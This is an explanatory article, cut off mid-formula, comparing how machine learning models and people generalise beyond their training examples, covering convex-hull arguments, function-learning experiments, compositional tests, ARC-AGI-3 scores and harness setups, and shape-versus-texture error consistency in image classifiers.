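# How machine learning models interpolate and extrapolate differently from humans, and the evidence from adversarial examples

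## What do interpolation and extrapolation mean for a learning system?

Machine learning builds a program by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules by hand. The examples are finite, so the program must also handle inputs it was not fitted to. Interpolation means answering for new inputs that lie among the examples, and extrapolation means answering for inputs that lie beyond them. People do both, and on ordinary cases they usually reach the same answers as a program that has learned from similar material. The best-known evidence that people and programs differ on other cases comes from adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered so slightly that people notice no change, yet the program gives a wrong answer and assigns it a high probability. This matters because engineers now fit programs to examples to steer cars, aircraft and robots, and somebody has to certify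 such a program as safe before it has encountered every situation it will have to handle.

### Fitting a function to examples

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, give the example of mangoes on a market stall. Each mango has a colour, from 0 (dark green) to 1 (dark brown), and a softness, from 0 (rock hard) to 1 (mushy), so each mango is a point in a square. A buyer has tasted some of them and marked them good or bad. Any division of the square into a "good" region and a "bad" region is a classifier, and the line between the regions is the decision boundary. An image is also a point, but in a space with more dimensions. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes (airplanes, cats, trucks and so on), has pictures of 32 by 32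 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each picture is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple arithmetic controlled by many adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random. Training runs examples through the network, measures the error in its outputs, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce that error, repeating these steps many thousands of times. For any picture, the trained network outputs one probability per class, say 0.97 for cat and 0.02 for dog. Its answer is the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Training raises the probability of the correct label on the training examples, but it doesn't fix what the confidence should be on other pictures, and that confidence need not match how often the classifier is right. Yousefzadeh (2021),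 in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, points out that a network trained on CIFAR-10 may confidently label a handwritten digit a cat.

To check that a network has learned more than its training examples, engineers test it on a test set of labelled examples that they kept out of training. If the network gets 95% of 10,000 test pictures right, they can estimate its accuracy to within about half a percentage point. This precision depends on the assumption, spelled out by Sterkenburg and colleagues, that the training examples and the new ones come independently from the same source, with the same frequencies. This source is called the training distribution. A test score therefore estimates performance on new inputs from the training distribution. It does not cover out-of-distribution inputs, which are of a kind that the source produces rarely or never.

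A learned controller is the same kind of object, but it turns sensor readings, or estimates of a vehicle's position and speed, into actions such as a steering angle, typically many times a second. It may learn by copying recorded human drivers or by trial and error in a simulator with a numerical reward. Its actions also change what its sensors pick up next, which engineers call a closed loop, so a small error can carry the vehicle into a situation unlike any training example.

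### Three points and infinitely many curves

Suppose a graph has three points on it: at 4 the value is 4, at 8 it is 8, at 11 it is 11. What is the value at 0? Almost everyone draws the straight line y = x and answers 0. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, set beside the line a cubic curve:

y = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

The added product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so the cubic passes through all three points, as the line does. At 0 it gives −352. The cubic also differs from the line between the points. At 6, the line gives 6 and the cubic gives 26. Multiplying the product by any other number gives another curve through the same three points. So infinitely many curves fit the points, and for any value at 0, there is a curve that has it.

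Ebtekar and colleagues use a finite version of the problem, where the possible functions can be counted. If inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps round at 19, then 19^16 functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the three observations, and exactly one nineteenth of them give any particular answer at 0. A learner that treated all these functions as equally likely would do no better than random guessing on inputs it had not seen. More examples would not help, because the same count applies to the remaining inputs. Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems.

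A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one rule over others that fit its examples equally well. Any learner that beats chance has one, including people. This bias can't ultimately come from experience. Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same counting argument to whole problems and show that past problems no more determine the next problem than three points determine the fourth. People's preference for straight lines comes from a lifetime of learning on top of evolution, and even evolution needed an uneven stock of starting material to select from, while a network's bias has a quite different history.

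Part of that bias comes from the network's architecture, which limits the functions it can express, and part comes from the training procedure, which selects one of the many weight settings that fit the examples. Yousefzadeh shows the effect of the training procedure using small networks that had to separate two groups of points in a plane. Three training regimes produced three 30-unit networks that all separated the training points perfectly, but their boundaries differed slightly among those points and had different shapes outside them. Two networks, like a network and a human, can therefore agree on the examples and disagree elsewhere.

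The popular hope that networks and people share a preference for simple rules has some support. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) discusses work by Mingard and colleagues, who studied which functions a network computes when its weights are random and found a bias toward functions with short descriptions. But the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. As Ebtekar and colleagues note, the function that rounds every number down to the nearest ten takes only a few words to state, yet a learner that looks for low-degree polynomials will fit it poorly. Two learners can therefore both favour simple rules and still extend the same examples differently, because a rule that is simple for one is contrived for the other. Sterkenburg and colleagues also argue that no theorem connects the kinds of simplicity researchers find in individual trained networks to success on new data, so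 explaining that success by simplicity assumes a link that has not been proved.

### Three ways of being inside the data

"Among the examples" can mean several things, and a good deal of argument about neural networks comes from mixing them up. (Statisticians add to the trouble by using "interpolation" for a perfect fit to the training data, in which sense both the line and the cubic interpolate. That usage is a separate matter.)

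The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, where the weights are never negative and add up to 1. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (Ord, 2024) defines interpolation as staying within the convex hull of the examples. In one dimension, the hull runs from the smallest example to the largest, so for 4, 8 and 11 it includes 6 but not 0. In two dimensions, it is a polygon, the shape a rubber band takes when it snaps tight around a set of pins. If each mango the buyer has tasted is a pin in the square, a new mango counts as interpolation if it falls within the band.

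**Inside the training distribution.** An input is inside the training distribution if the source of the training examples would plausibly produce it. This criterion can disagree with the convex hull criterion. For example, an equal blend of two training photographs, one of a cat and one of a truck, is inside the hull because it is a weighted average of examples, but no ordinary camera would have taken it. A new snapshot of a cat is typical of the source whether or not it lies inside the hull.

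An input can be unlike every training example and still follow the rule that generated them. For example, the rule a child learns for adding two-digit numbers also covers thirty-digit numbers. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes an experiment in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus trained a small network to return whatever number it received, using only even numbers. The network worked on nearby even numbers but produced nonsense for odd ones. The number 7 is inside the convex hull of the training examples, since it lies between 6 and 8 on the number line, but it is outside the training distribution, which contained no odd numbers. The rule "return the input" still applies to it.

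The same example shows how much the hull depends on notation. In binary, every even number ends in 0, so the last digit never varies in training and every odd number falls outside the hull. Ord uses a separate term, hyperpolation, for going beyond the examples in a direction in which they never varied.

The most useful sense of interpolation for judging whether a program will behave sensibly on new inputs is that the same rule covers them and the training data. This is also the hardest sense to check, because it requires some knowledge of the rule. With such knowledge, extrapolation can come with guarantees. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves error rates for polynomials and neural networks outside the region of their training data, in very many dimensions, assuming that the target function is smooth and grows smoother in its later coordinates. The guarantee depends on that assumption, and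 nobody has a comparable description of the function that maps photographs to the label "cat".

### Why high-dimensional data lie outside the hull

Hull membership, by contrast, is easy to compute. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) applied the definition literally and argued that above about 100 dimensions, a new sample almost never falls in the convex hull of the training set. By that definition, every current image classifier extrapolates on almost every image.

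A little arithmetic makes it plausible that new points in high dimensions fall outside the convex hull of the training examples. Take points with 100 coordinates, each drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The squares of the coordinates add up to about 100, so a typical point lies about 10 units from the centre. The hull can contain a new point only if at least one training example reaches as far from the centre in that point's direction. Otherwise, a flat wall at the new point would have every example on its near side. Along any single direction, the examples follow an ordinary bell curve, and the chance that a given example reaches 10 standard deviations is below e^(−50), about one in 5 × 10^21. A training set would need roughly that many examples or more to be likely to contain the point, whereas Balestriero and colleagues had about a million from ImageNet, a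 large collection of photographs.

Brazitikos, Giannopoulos and Pafis (2022), in *Threshold for the expected measure of random polytopes*, prove that for bell-curve data in n dimensions, this changeover happens at around e^(n/2) examples. The hull contains almost no new points when the number of examples is well below that threshold, and almost all of them when it is well above. The formula gives roughly 150 examples at 10 dimensions, 22,000 at 20, 3.3 million at 30 and 5 × 10^21 at 100, though the figures at the low end are rough because the theorem concerns large n. The threshold is higher for points spread evenly through a cube, at about 10^33 for 100 dimensions. For a ball, Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz (2020), in *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes*, cite a requirement of roughly n^(n/2) points, or 10^100 at 100 dimensions.

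Photographs are much more orderly than random points, but the share that falls inside the hull also drops sharply as dimensions are added. Balestriero and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet, which summarises each picture in 512 internal numbers, and picked some of those numbers at random. The hull of the training pictures contained 90% of the test pictures when they used 10 numbers, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30. Earlier the same year, Yousefzadeh had found that every test image in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, lies outside the hull of its training set. The farthest CIFAR-10 test image was about a quarter of the hull's diameter away, and scrambling the pixels increased the distances by orders of magnitude. Yousefzadeh therefore distinguishes moderate extrapolation within the scope of the training data from leaving that scope altogether, as when a shoe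 classifier is given a scan of a liver.

If nearly every picture is outside the hull, hull membership cannot separate the pictures a network gets right from those it gets wrong, so "models always extrapolate" does not mean that models perform well. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that this definition of extrapolation is a poor guide to performance and call for a better one. By contrast, *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) gives the hull a key role in assessing how well learning algorithms generalise. However, that study scored performance inside and outside the hull separately, which is only possible where some test points fall on each side.

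### The reply from inside the network

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the arithmetic but objects to the choice of space. If two training points lie on a line with some test points between them, every test point is inside the hull of the training points. Suppose a network has two units that each respond most strongly at a different place along that line. If each point is plotted by the two units' responses instead, the path from one training point to the other bends. The test points then lie off the straight segment joining its ends, so the change of coordinates alone has put them outside the hull.

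To look for better coordinates, Bonnasse-Gahot trained several small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and studied the 128-unit layer just before the output. A second network, an autoencoder, compressed those 128 activities to 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and then reconstructed them. If the original network classified as well from the reconstructed activities, the compressed version must have kept everything the task required. Eight numbers were enough, in some cases four, and the more accurate networks needed fewer. In this smaller space, the vast majority of test samples lay inside the convex hull of the training set, which counts as interpolation under Balestriero and colleagues' definition.

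Falling inside the hull is close to automatic in a space with so few dimensions. The bell-curve formula puts the threshold for eight dimensions at about 55 examples, and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures are ample even if the formula is off by a factor of a hundred. The informative finding is how few dimensions the networks use.

 

The reply's stronger finding is that closeness to a training example predicts a correct answer clearly better than being inside the hull does. Bonnasse-Gahot could compare the two because, with a bottleneck of 16 numbers, only about half of the test samples fell inside the hull. Networks were more prone to error on samples inside the hull but far from any training example, and tended to be right on samples outside it but close to one. The effect of hull membership itself was unreliable across networks and data sets, so the hull is the wrong criterion whichever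 space it is drawn in.

The networks and the two image collections were small, and the distances were measured in the networks' own internal spaces. This matters for any comparison with people, because two pictures that look identical to a person may be far apart in such a space. Freeborn thinks both sides of the dispute are probably right, in that most predictions are extrapolation from the hull but also close to interpolation along the much thinner surface on which natural images lie. Freeborn expects networks to do poorly beyond that surface, because the regularities they learn often don't hold far from the training data.

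### What would count as a different rule

The claim at issue is that models and people can agree on familiar inputs and still follow different rules elsewhere. On the graph with three points, the line and the cubic agree at 4, 8 and 11, so we can tell which one someone has in mind only by testing other inputs, such as 0 or 6. Similarly, a model's agreement with people on a test set drawn from its training distribution is almost no evidence for or against the claim. A drop in accuracy on strange pictures is also weak evidence by itself, because people do worse in fog too, and a model might follow the human rule but apply it badly.

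The pattern of answers is more informative. The claim would gain support if models and people made mistakes on different images more often than their accuracies alone would explain, if models gave confident answers to images in which people see nothing, or if a model's answer changed after alterations that people ignore but not after ones they find drastic. The claim would lose support if models and people made the same mistakes, or if people under time pressure tended to give the same wrong answers as models. If the differences shrank as models trained on more varied data, the cause would seem to be a lack of experience more than a different way of generalising.

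Any two learners differ on some inputs, as Yousefzadeh's three small networks did, and so do any two people, so some difference between models and people is to be expected. The claim that they generalize differently is informative only if models depart from people on unfamiliar inputs where people largely agree with one another.

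## How do people and learning algorithms carry a rule beyond the cases they have seen?

The example of three points on a graph resembles function learning, an experiment that psychologists have run since the 1960s. A participant sees a number, often drawn as the length of a bar, guesses the second number that goes with it, and then sees the right answer. After enough rounds, the experimenter stops giving the answers and asks about new inputs, some between the practised ones and some beyond them. The experiment suits this question because the experimenter controls exactly where the examples end and can train a learning algorithm on the same pairs of numbers.

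### Rising straight lines

DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation: The Sine Qua Non for Abstraction in Function Learning*, trained people on inputs from the middle of a scale, then tested them across the whole scale. The hidden rule was linear for some participants and exponential or quadratic for others. People did about as well on new inputs within the practised range as on the inputs they had practised. Outside that range they did worse, and their answers followed a nearly straight line roughly in the direction the function had been heading.

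This counts against the simplest account of human learning, in which people store examples and give the remembered answer to the nearest one. Under that account, people would give the same answer to every case beyond the edge of the stored range. DeLosh and colleagues proposed a model called EXAM, which also stores examples but answers a new question by drawing a line through the remembered examples closest to it.

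Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007), in *Iterated Learning*, studied people's preference for straight lines with a version of the telephone game. One person learned a function from examples, and that person's test answers became the next person's examples, and so on along a chain. Some chains started from a rising line, others from a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random pairs. Most ended at a rising straight line regardless of the start. The influence of the original examples fades after a few people, so the function at the end of the chain mostly reflects what the learners expected before they saw any examples.

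People can also extrapolate patterns more complex than straight lines. In *Compositional Inductive Biases in Function Learning* (2017), Schulz, Tenenbaum and colleagues showed people the beginning of a graph and asked which continuation looked right. Some continuations came from a model that builds patterns by adding and multiplying a few parts (a line, a repeating wave, a smooth wiggle). Others came from an equally flexible model without such parts. People preferred the continuations built from parts. For example, when a wave climbs as it repeats, they expect it to keep repeating and climbing.

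### One parabola, three answers

We can give a learning algorithm the same kind of problem. Its examples follow the rule y = x², with x between −2 and 2, and it can have as many of them as we like. It must then predict y at x = 4, where the correct answer is 16.

The usual building block of a simple neural network is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. With one input, its graph is a flat line and a straight slope that meet at a kink. A network with one input adds these pieces together, so its output is a chain of straight segments with a limited number of kinks. Training moves the kinks to where they reduce the error, which is among the training examples. Past the last kink, the output continues in a straight line.

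In the ideal case, the network follows the parabola closely up to x = 2, where the height and slope are both 4. It then keeps that slope, so at x = 4 it gives 4 + 4 × 2 = 12. A coarser network whose last segment runs from x = 1.5 to x = 2 would have a slope of 3.5 and give 11.

Far enough from the origin in any direction, the output of a finite ReLU network follows a straight line. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that the output of very wide networks approaches a straight line quickly, under simplifying assumptions about training. They also proved that such a network extrapolates correctly if the true rule is linear and the examples cover enough directions. For a curved rule, this suggests putting the curvature into the inputs. A network that learns to square numbers from x² instead of x only has to learn a straight line, so it answers 16 when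 x is 4.

A Gaussian kernel method instead places a bell-shaped bump over each example and predicts with a weighted sum of the bumps. At distance d from its example, a bump has shrunk to exp(−d²/2ℓ²) of its full height, where ℓ is a width that the user chooses or fits to the data. Suppose ℓ is 0.5. The nearest example to x = 4 is 2 away, or four widths, and there its bump has fallen to e^(−8), about one three-thousandth of its full height. The other bumps are smaller still. The prediction is therefore close to the method's baseline, which is zero by default, or the average of the training outputs if the user subtracted that average first. The average of x² between −2 and 2 is 4/3. With wider bumps, the prediction still returns to the baseline, but farther from the examples.

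| | Value at x = 4 | Value at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The true rule, y = x² | 16 | 100 |
| Idealised ReLU network | 12 | 36 |
| Idealised Gaussian kernel, starting from the average | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The kernel's prediction is the worst of the three, but its probabilistic form, the Gaussian process, also outputs an uncertainty that grows as the input moves away from the training examples. A ReLU classifier's confidence typically climbs towards 100% instead, because its score for each class continues along a straight line and the gap between the highest score and the next usually widens.

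A person who followed the EXAM recipe would also say about 12, so the ReLU network's answer to this problem looks somewhat human. But a person who recognises the squares would say 16. And if the examples trace five periods of a wave, people generally expect a sixth, whereas the network continues in a straight line after its last kink.

### A network with human habits

A network can also learn how to learn, so none of this proves that it must extrapolate differently from people. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) asked what would happen if a network learned only from everyday prediction problems. They had a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, invent about 10,000 of these problems. The model proposed a pair of quantities, such as calories eaten and body weight, then supplied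 matching values. About 75% of the resulting functions were linear, 12% exponential, 7% quadratic and 6% periodic. The linear functions mostly increased and passed near zero.

The researchers then trained a network across all these problems. In each one, the network saw some pairs and had to predict the next. Training adjusted its weights only to make it a better learner over the whole collection, an approach called meta-learning. Afterwards the weights stayed fixed, and the network learned each new function only from the pairs it was shown.

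The trained network showed several well-known patterns of human learning. It learned rising lines better than falling ones, with an average squared error of 0.53 against 0.93. It did better on functions that only rise or only fall than on those that change direction, better on non-repeating functions than on repeating ones, and slightly better between its examples than beyond them. It also reproduced a finding by the psychologists Kwantes and Neal, whose participants saw inputs from 30 to 70 and then gave answers for the rest of a scale from 0 to 100. Outside the practised range, people's answers were too low, as if the line were pulled towards zero, and so were the network's.

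Comparing models with people's drawings is a more demanding test. In an experiment by Little and colleagues, participants looked at 24 scatter plots and drew the curve they thought lay behind each. Jagadish and colleagues compared those drawings with the predictions of their network and of a second meta-learned model, whose practice problems came from a mix of functions that researchers had specified by hand. The choice of practice problems mattered more when people had to extend the curve beyond the points. When the points filled the plot, the squared error was 0.017 for their network and 0.026 for the second model. When the points covered only the middle 40%, the errors were 0.022 and 0.042.

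The origin of these habits is open to doubt. Language models learn from what people write, so the 10,000 problems may contain people's beliefs about how quantities relate as well as the facts. Jagadish and colleagues compared the problems with real-world data sets and argue that the mix reflects regularities in the environment. Either way, a network can learn the human bias towards rising lines from suitable problems, at least for functions of a single number.

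### Rules made of parts

Much of what people extend is a way of combining parts rather than a curve. Someone who learns a new verb, say "to dax", can immediately dax twice, or dax and then jump, without having seen anyone do either. Linguists use the term compositionality for the way the meaning of a whole follows from its parts and how they combine.

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2018) introduced SCAN, a test of whether networks can apply a learned rule to new combinations. The inputs are commands such as "jump twice" or "walk left and run", and the correct output is the sequence of actions. When the researchers split the roughly 20,000 commands at random into training and test sets, the recurrent networks of the time got over 99% of the test commands right. In another split, the training set contained "jump" only on its own, but included the other verbs in every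 kind of combination. Accuracy on new commands such as "jump twice" fell to about 1%. Networks trained on short action sequences also failed on most of the longer ones. The random split did not reveal either failure because nearly every test command closely resembled a training command.

These results no longer describe the state of the art, and Lake and Baroni themselves overturned part of them. In *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-learning Neural Network* (2023), they first gave people a miniature language of nonsense words that stood for coloured circles and for operations on them, such as repeating a circle three times. From a handful of examples, people worked out new phrases correctly about 80% of the time. Their mistakes were also systematic. For instance, they matched one word to one circle, or kept the circles in the order of the words when the grammar called for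 reversing them.

Lake and Baroni then trained a standard type of network on a long series of such miniature languages. Word meanings changed from one language to the next, so the network could improve only by learning how to combine parts. It reached about the same accuracy as people and made similar mistakes, and a version of the method almost eliminated the errors on the "jump" test. However, the training material included human-style mistakes, which makes it less surprising that the network reproduced them. The method also still failed completely on SCAN's longer sequences, a kind of novelty that its training had not included.

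The 2023 work and the work on function learning both suggest that practice on many small problems can teach a network to extend a rule much as people do. This ability is roughly limited to the range of problems practised, so a sceptic will want a test on a kind of problem that nobody has practised.

### Games without instructions

This was the aim of ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Each game shows a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and accepts a few keys, a click on a cell, or both (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). The player is told to win but is given no rules or specific goal. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols such as green for "go", so that a player needs only basic notions of objects, shapes, simple physics and things that pursue goals. Later levels are harder and combine what the player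 learned in earlier ones. The foundation made 25 games public and withheld the other 110, which it designed to be harder than the public games and unlike them.

The score depends on the number of actions. For each level that a model finishes, it earns

(actions by the human baseline ÷ actions by the model)²

so a model that needs 100 actions where the baseline is 10 earns 1%, and one that needs twice the baseline earns 25%. Internal reasoning costs nothing. A cap slightly above the baseline limits the reward for unusually quick solutions, and later levels weigh more: in a game with five levels, the first counts for one fifteenth and the last for five fifteenths. The result isn't a share of games won. A model that plays the first three of five levels at the human pace and then gets stuck scores 40%, while one that finishes all five with twice the actions scores 25%.

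A system that finished only the introductory level of every such game, at the human pace, would score 6.7%. When the benchmark launched, none of the most capable models reached 1%. The highest score in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper is 0.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

A typical person would score well below 100% on ARC-AGI-3, so a model that scores 100% has done considerably better than that person. The ARC Prize Foundation paid nearly 500 members of the public to play at a test centre in San Francisco, with about ten people per game and one attempt each. It first used the second-best player as the baseline, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. In April it switched to the median player on each level so that one lucky run could not set the standard, but this median includes only people who finished the level. The foundation's statement that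 humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people finished each one. In the table that accompanies ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people completed the public games in 145 of 342 plays (42%), and only 2 of 14 players finished one of the games.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

Scores rose steeply between July and November. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 7.8% in early July and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.2% two weeks later. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one test setup and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *Results* also lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, dated 17 November, but doesn't name the setup. According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a report on the foundation's results of 4 December, that score, like GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, came from the more generous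 setup.

The setups differ in the harness, the software that passes the game's frames to the model, returns the model's actions to the game, and controls what the model can look back on. The foundation's standard harness carries forward only whatever notes the model writes in its visible replies, and discards the model's private reasoning after every move. The alternative, the provider adapter, keeps the private reasoning from move to move and condenses old material when the record gets long, using features that the model's developer offers to all its customers.

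| Model | Standard harness | With retained reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The 38.3% is OpenAI's own measurement, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The last two rows come from Faisal, who puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on the standard harness with 81.2%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that comparisons across the columns are misleading. News reports compared 99.9% with 7.8%, but the like-for-like rise was still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

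The foundation defends the standard harness on the grounds that a truly general system should manage with it and that it treats all developers alike. Yet the people in the test centre could remember what they had been thinking a move ago, while a model on the standard harness loses its private reasoning after each keypress and has only a notepad. The adapter is closer to the human test in this respect. With the adapter and the reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7%, so much of what the standard harness measures seems to be skill at note-taking.

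A harness built for these particular games, however, may contain the designer's solution. Researchers at Duke University wrote one while looking at three public games. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that with this harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, makes the same distinction. He accepts general features that any customer can use, but not software built with knowledge of the benchmark.

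### Human-level scores and human-like generalisation

With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models began to finish the games. The result also contradicts the stronger claim that models of this kind can only repeat patterns close to their training data, because the withheld games were new to Astra and blind search would have used far more actions. Astra wrote compact notes on each game's rules, in a shorthand it made up as it played, and planned from them.

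It is harder to tell how far the games were a new kind of task for the models. The developers of models released after March 2026 knew the format. The foundation believes this problem affected its two earlier tests, which used still puzzles, because a developer can generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them until little in the test is unfamiliar. For example, Google's Gemini 3 used those tests' number codes for colours in its reasoning, although it had not been given the codes.

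Evidence from outside the ARC Prize Foundation is mixed. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor on Witness, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. It identified the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than the older model on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on games of the genre. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation replied that one bad game may be a fluke, and that the older model also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games while trailing far behind overall. Both could be right, and two games are too few to tell. If Opus 5 did practise on similar games, its ability would still be real, since people also bring years of experience with games, but how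 far that ability extended would depend on what the developer chose to train it on.

The ability is also far from universal among current models. According to ARC Prize, the October version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scores 94.5% and 78.1% on the two older ARC tests but 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 96.5%, 81.7% and 2.6% on the same three tests. The harness may explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it. A model can evidently be good at inferring a rule from static examples without being good at finding one by acting.

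Learning a rule quickly is different from extending it as a person would. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, someone who wrongly supposes that the red block is a wall finds out on the next move, loses an action or two, and revises. A learner who must name a value at x = 4 after seeing examples up to 2 gets no such feedback. The games are also deterministic with a fixed goal, so players can discover wrong guesses in few actions. Because the score counts actions until success, two players can earn the same 100% after quite different first guesses. Finding out whether models and people start from the same guesses would require comparing their opening moves. This comparison is possible because the foundation has published step-by-step records of all 342 human plays of the public games, and of model runs on the same games.

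## Do people and image classifiers make the same mistakes on unfamiliar pictures?

People and classifiers in these experiments give one answer for each unfamiliar picture and get no feedback, so the experiments show first guesses more directly than the ARC-AGI-3 games do. The pictures are noisy, blurred, faded, reduced to an outline or assembled from parts of different things. Unlike adversarial examples, they were not tuned to make a particular model fail.

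### Noise, blur and elephant skin

Much later work builds on *Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Temme and colleagues, 2018). The researchers took photographs from 16 everyday categories, such as cats, bottles and trucks, and degraded them in 12 ways, such as adding random speckle, lowering the contrast or blurring. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of the 16 categories, making about 83,000 choices in total. Three networks trained on ImageNet classified the same pictures. People and networks did about equally well on clean photographs, but the networks' accuracy fell faster than people's under nearly every distortion.

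A network trained on one type of distortion beat people on that type but gained little on others. For example, training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did not prepare a network for uniform noise, which shifts every pixel's brightness by a random amount. The two kinds of noise look much alike to people, who need no separate practice for each.

A year later, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) proposed an explanation in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, scans a picture with small filters and combines their outputs over many layers.) They made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* describes a cat with the cracked grey skin of an elephant, a bear made of aluminium cans and an airplane filled with clock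 faces. Among answers that named one of the two objects, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, compared with 22% for a standard network called ResNet-50.

Classifying by outline and classifying by texture are two rules that agree on ordinary photographs, where a cat's outline comes with a cat's fur. They give different answers only when someone makes an image that combines the outline of one category with the texture of another.

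Such cue-conflict pictures show which cue determines the answer when shape and texture suggest different objects. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) distinguishes this preference from how much a network uses each cue on ordinary photographs, which the pictures don't measure. A network may encode the shape in its inner layers and still classify the picture by its texture. The measured preference also depends on how recognisable each cue is and on which labels the experimenter allows.

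### Counting shared mistakes

Even on strange pictures, two observers can fail equally often for different reasons. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, therefore proposed error consistency, a measure of whether two observers fail on the same pictures. It uses Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between raters:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

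Two observers agree on a picture if both get it right or both get it wrong. Their expected agreement is how often they would agree, given their accuracies, if their errors were independent.

Suppose two observers each name 80 out of 100 pictures correctly. With independent errors, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the pictures and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so the expected agreement is 0.68. If they are actually right or wrong together on 80 pictures, then

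kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

In this case both fail on ten pictures, compared with the four expected by chance. With the same accuracies, kappa would be 1 if both observers failed on the same 20 pictures, and −0.25 if they had no failures in common. A table of accuracies would show 80% for both observers in all three cases.

Kappa counts only whether each answer is right or wrong, so if one observer calls a blurred cat a dog and the other calls it a truck, they count as agreeing. Its maximum possible value is also lower when the two accuracies differ. If a model gets 95% right and a person 80%, kappa cannot exceed about 0.35, even if the person also misses every picture the model gets wrong. A low kappa for a model that outperforms people therefore partly reflects the difference in accuracy, and the comparison is cleaner on pictures where their accuracies are similar.

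### What larger training sets changed

Models improved for years on clear photographs, but many still struggled with distorted ones (Machine Learning for Science, 2022). In *Partial Success in Closing the Gap Between Human and Machine Vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) studied how much training on more data would help. They compared 90 people with 52 models on 17 sets of unusual pictures. Some of the models were trained on hundreds of times as many images as ImageNet contains.

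By 2021, the best models matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the 17 sets, so the claim that networks cannot handle noise and blur was already out of date. Kappa between models and people tended to rise with the size of the training set but stayed well below kappa between two people. Models agreed with each other far more than with people, even when their training methods were quite different. CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match 400 million pictures with their captions, was among the most human-like.

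### Distortions sorted by how hard people find them

Averaging over all strengths of a distortion can mislead, because mild distortions produce few errors to compare, and strong ones leave people guessing, with no human pattern for a model to match. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 14 of the 17 picture sets after sorting the distortions by their effect on people.

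For each type and strength of distortion, they converted people's accuracy a into log-odds, ln(a / (1 − a)), and compared the result with undistorted pictures:

score = (mean log-odds, distorted − mean log-odds, undistorted) / standard deviation, undistorted

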